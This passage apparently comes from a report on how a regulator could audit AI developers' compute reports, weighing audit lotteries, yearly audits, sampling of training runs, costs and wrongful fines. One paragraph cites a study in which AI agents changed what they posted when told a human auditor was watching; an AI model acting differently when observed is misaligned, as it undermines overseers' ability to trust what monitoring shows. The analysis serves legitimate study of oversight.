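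These results agree with the argument for frequent audits, but they are weak evidence about companies, which can read the law and work out p × F before anyone audits them. A model in training doesn't plan ahead in this way. The training process adjusts it after each batch of answers, and a rare, very large fine makes that adjustment erratic. Wang and colleagues attribute part of their result to this effect, which has no clear equivalent in how companies make decisions.

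The experiment also involved far more audits than the regulator in the example, which carries out four a year. Each training run produced about 307,000 answers, so even a 2% audit rate meant about 6,000 audits. The models were small, with one to two billion parameters, and the experiment measured the quality of their answers rather than whether a report was true. Wang and colleagues make no claim about real regulators.

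AI systems that can read a warning may still react to it differently from people. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) reports that when researchers told AI agents that a human auditor was reviewing their chat, the agents posted twice as much about their own tasks. The agents may have wrongly assumed, as a company's lawyers would not, that the auditor wanted to hear about problems.

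### Auditing every large developer every year

With only ten developers, the regulator could audit all of them every year. The detection probability would then be 70%, enough to deter the example developer even if it kept its gain. No developer could make the others less likely to be audited by lying, because each would face an audit however many reports were below the threshold. The regulator would also catch developers that admit to being above the threshold but understate their compute. Outsiders could easily monitor whether the regulator kept its promise to audit everyone, since they would notice if it skipped a company.

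India's personal data protection rules similarly require an independent auditor to check every "significant" data company once a year, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

Lotteries would still be useful inside each company. The regulator could keep the audit date secret and choose at random which data centres, chips and days of logs its auditors examine. A developer that doesn't know which site the auditors will visit has to keep all its records consistent.

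Checking a random sample of training runs saves less. Suppose a developer has four runs large enough that one of them might secretly have crossed the threshold. If auditors fully check three of the four, the chance of detecting a false figure falls from 70% to 52.5%. If they check two, it falls to 35%, below both break-even points. Auditors can safely skip runs that are far too small to have crossed the threshold, but they should check nearly all of the others.

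At the invented price of 5 million each, ten audits a year would cost 50 million, two and a half times as much as four. If each developer paid for its own audit through a fee to the regulator, the example developer would pay 0.025% of its turnover. A start-up with a turnover of 100 million would pay 5%, which is a reason to limit yearly audits to large developers and leave smaller ones in a lottery under the cut-off rule.

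The five audits of developers already above the threshold are the hardest to justify, because those developers have less to gain from a false figure. A regulator short of money could check only their paperwork. Beer and colleagues report that in US tax enforcement, an in-person audit costs $6,418 on average and an audit by letter costs $564. If compute audits had a similar cost ratio, ten paper checks would cost less than one full audit, but they would find much less.

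Honest developers would also have to open their records to outsiders every year, which increases the risk that trade secrets leak. More audits would mean more mistakes too. If each audit of an honest developer had a 1% chance of wrongly finding a false report, ten audits a year would produce at least one such finding in about 10% of years, compared with 4% for four audits. With a penalty of 600 million, each honest developer's expected loss from wrongful fines would be 6 million a year, more than the audit itself costs. The regulator could reduce this loss by having a second team repeat the measurement before it imposes a fine.
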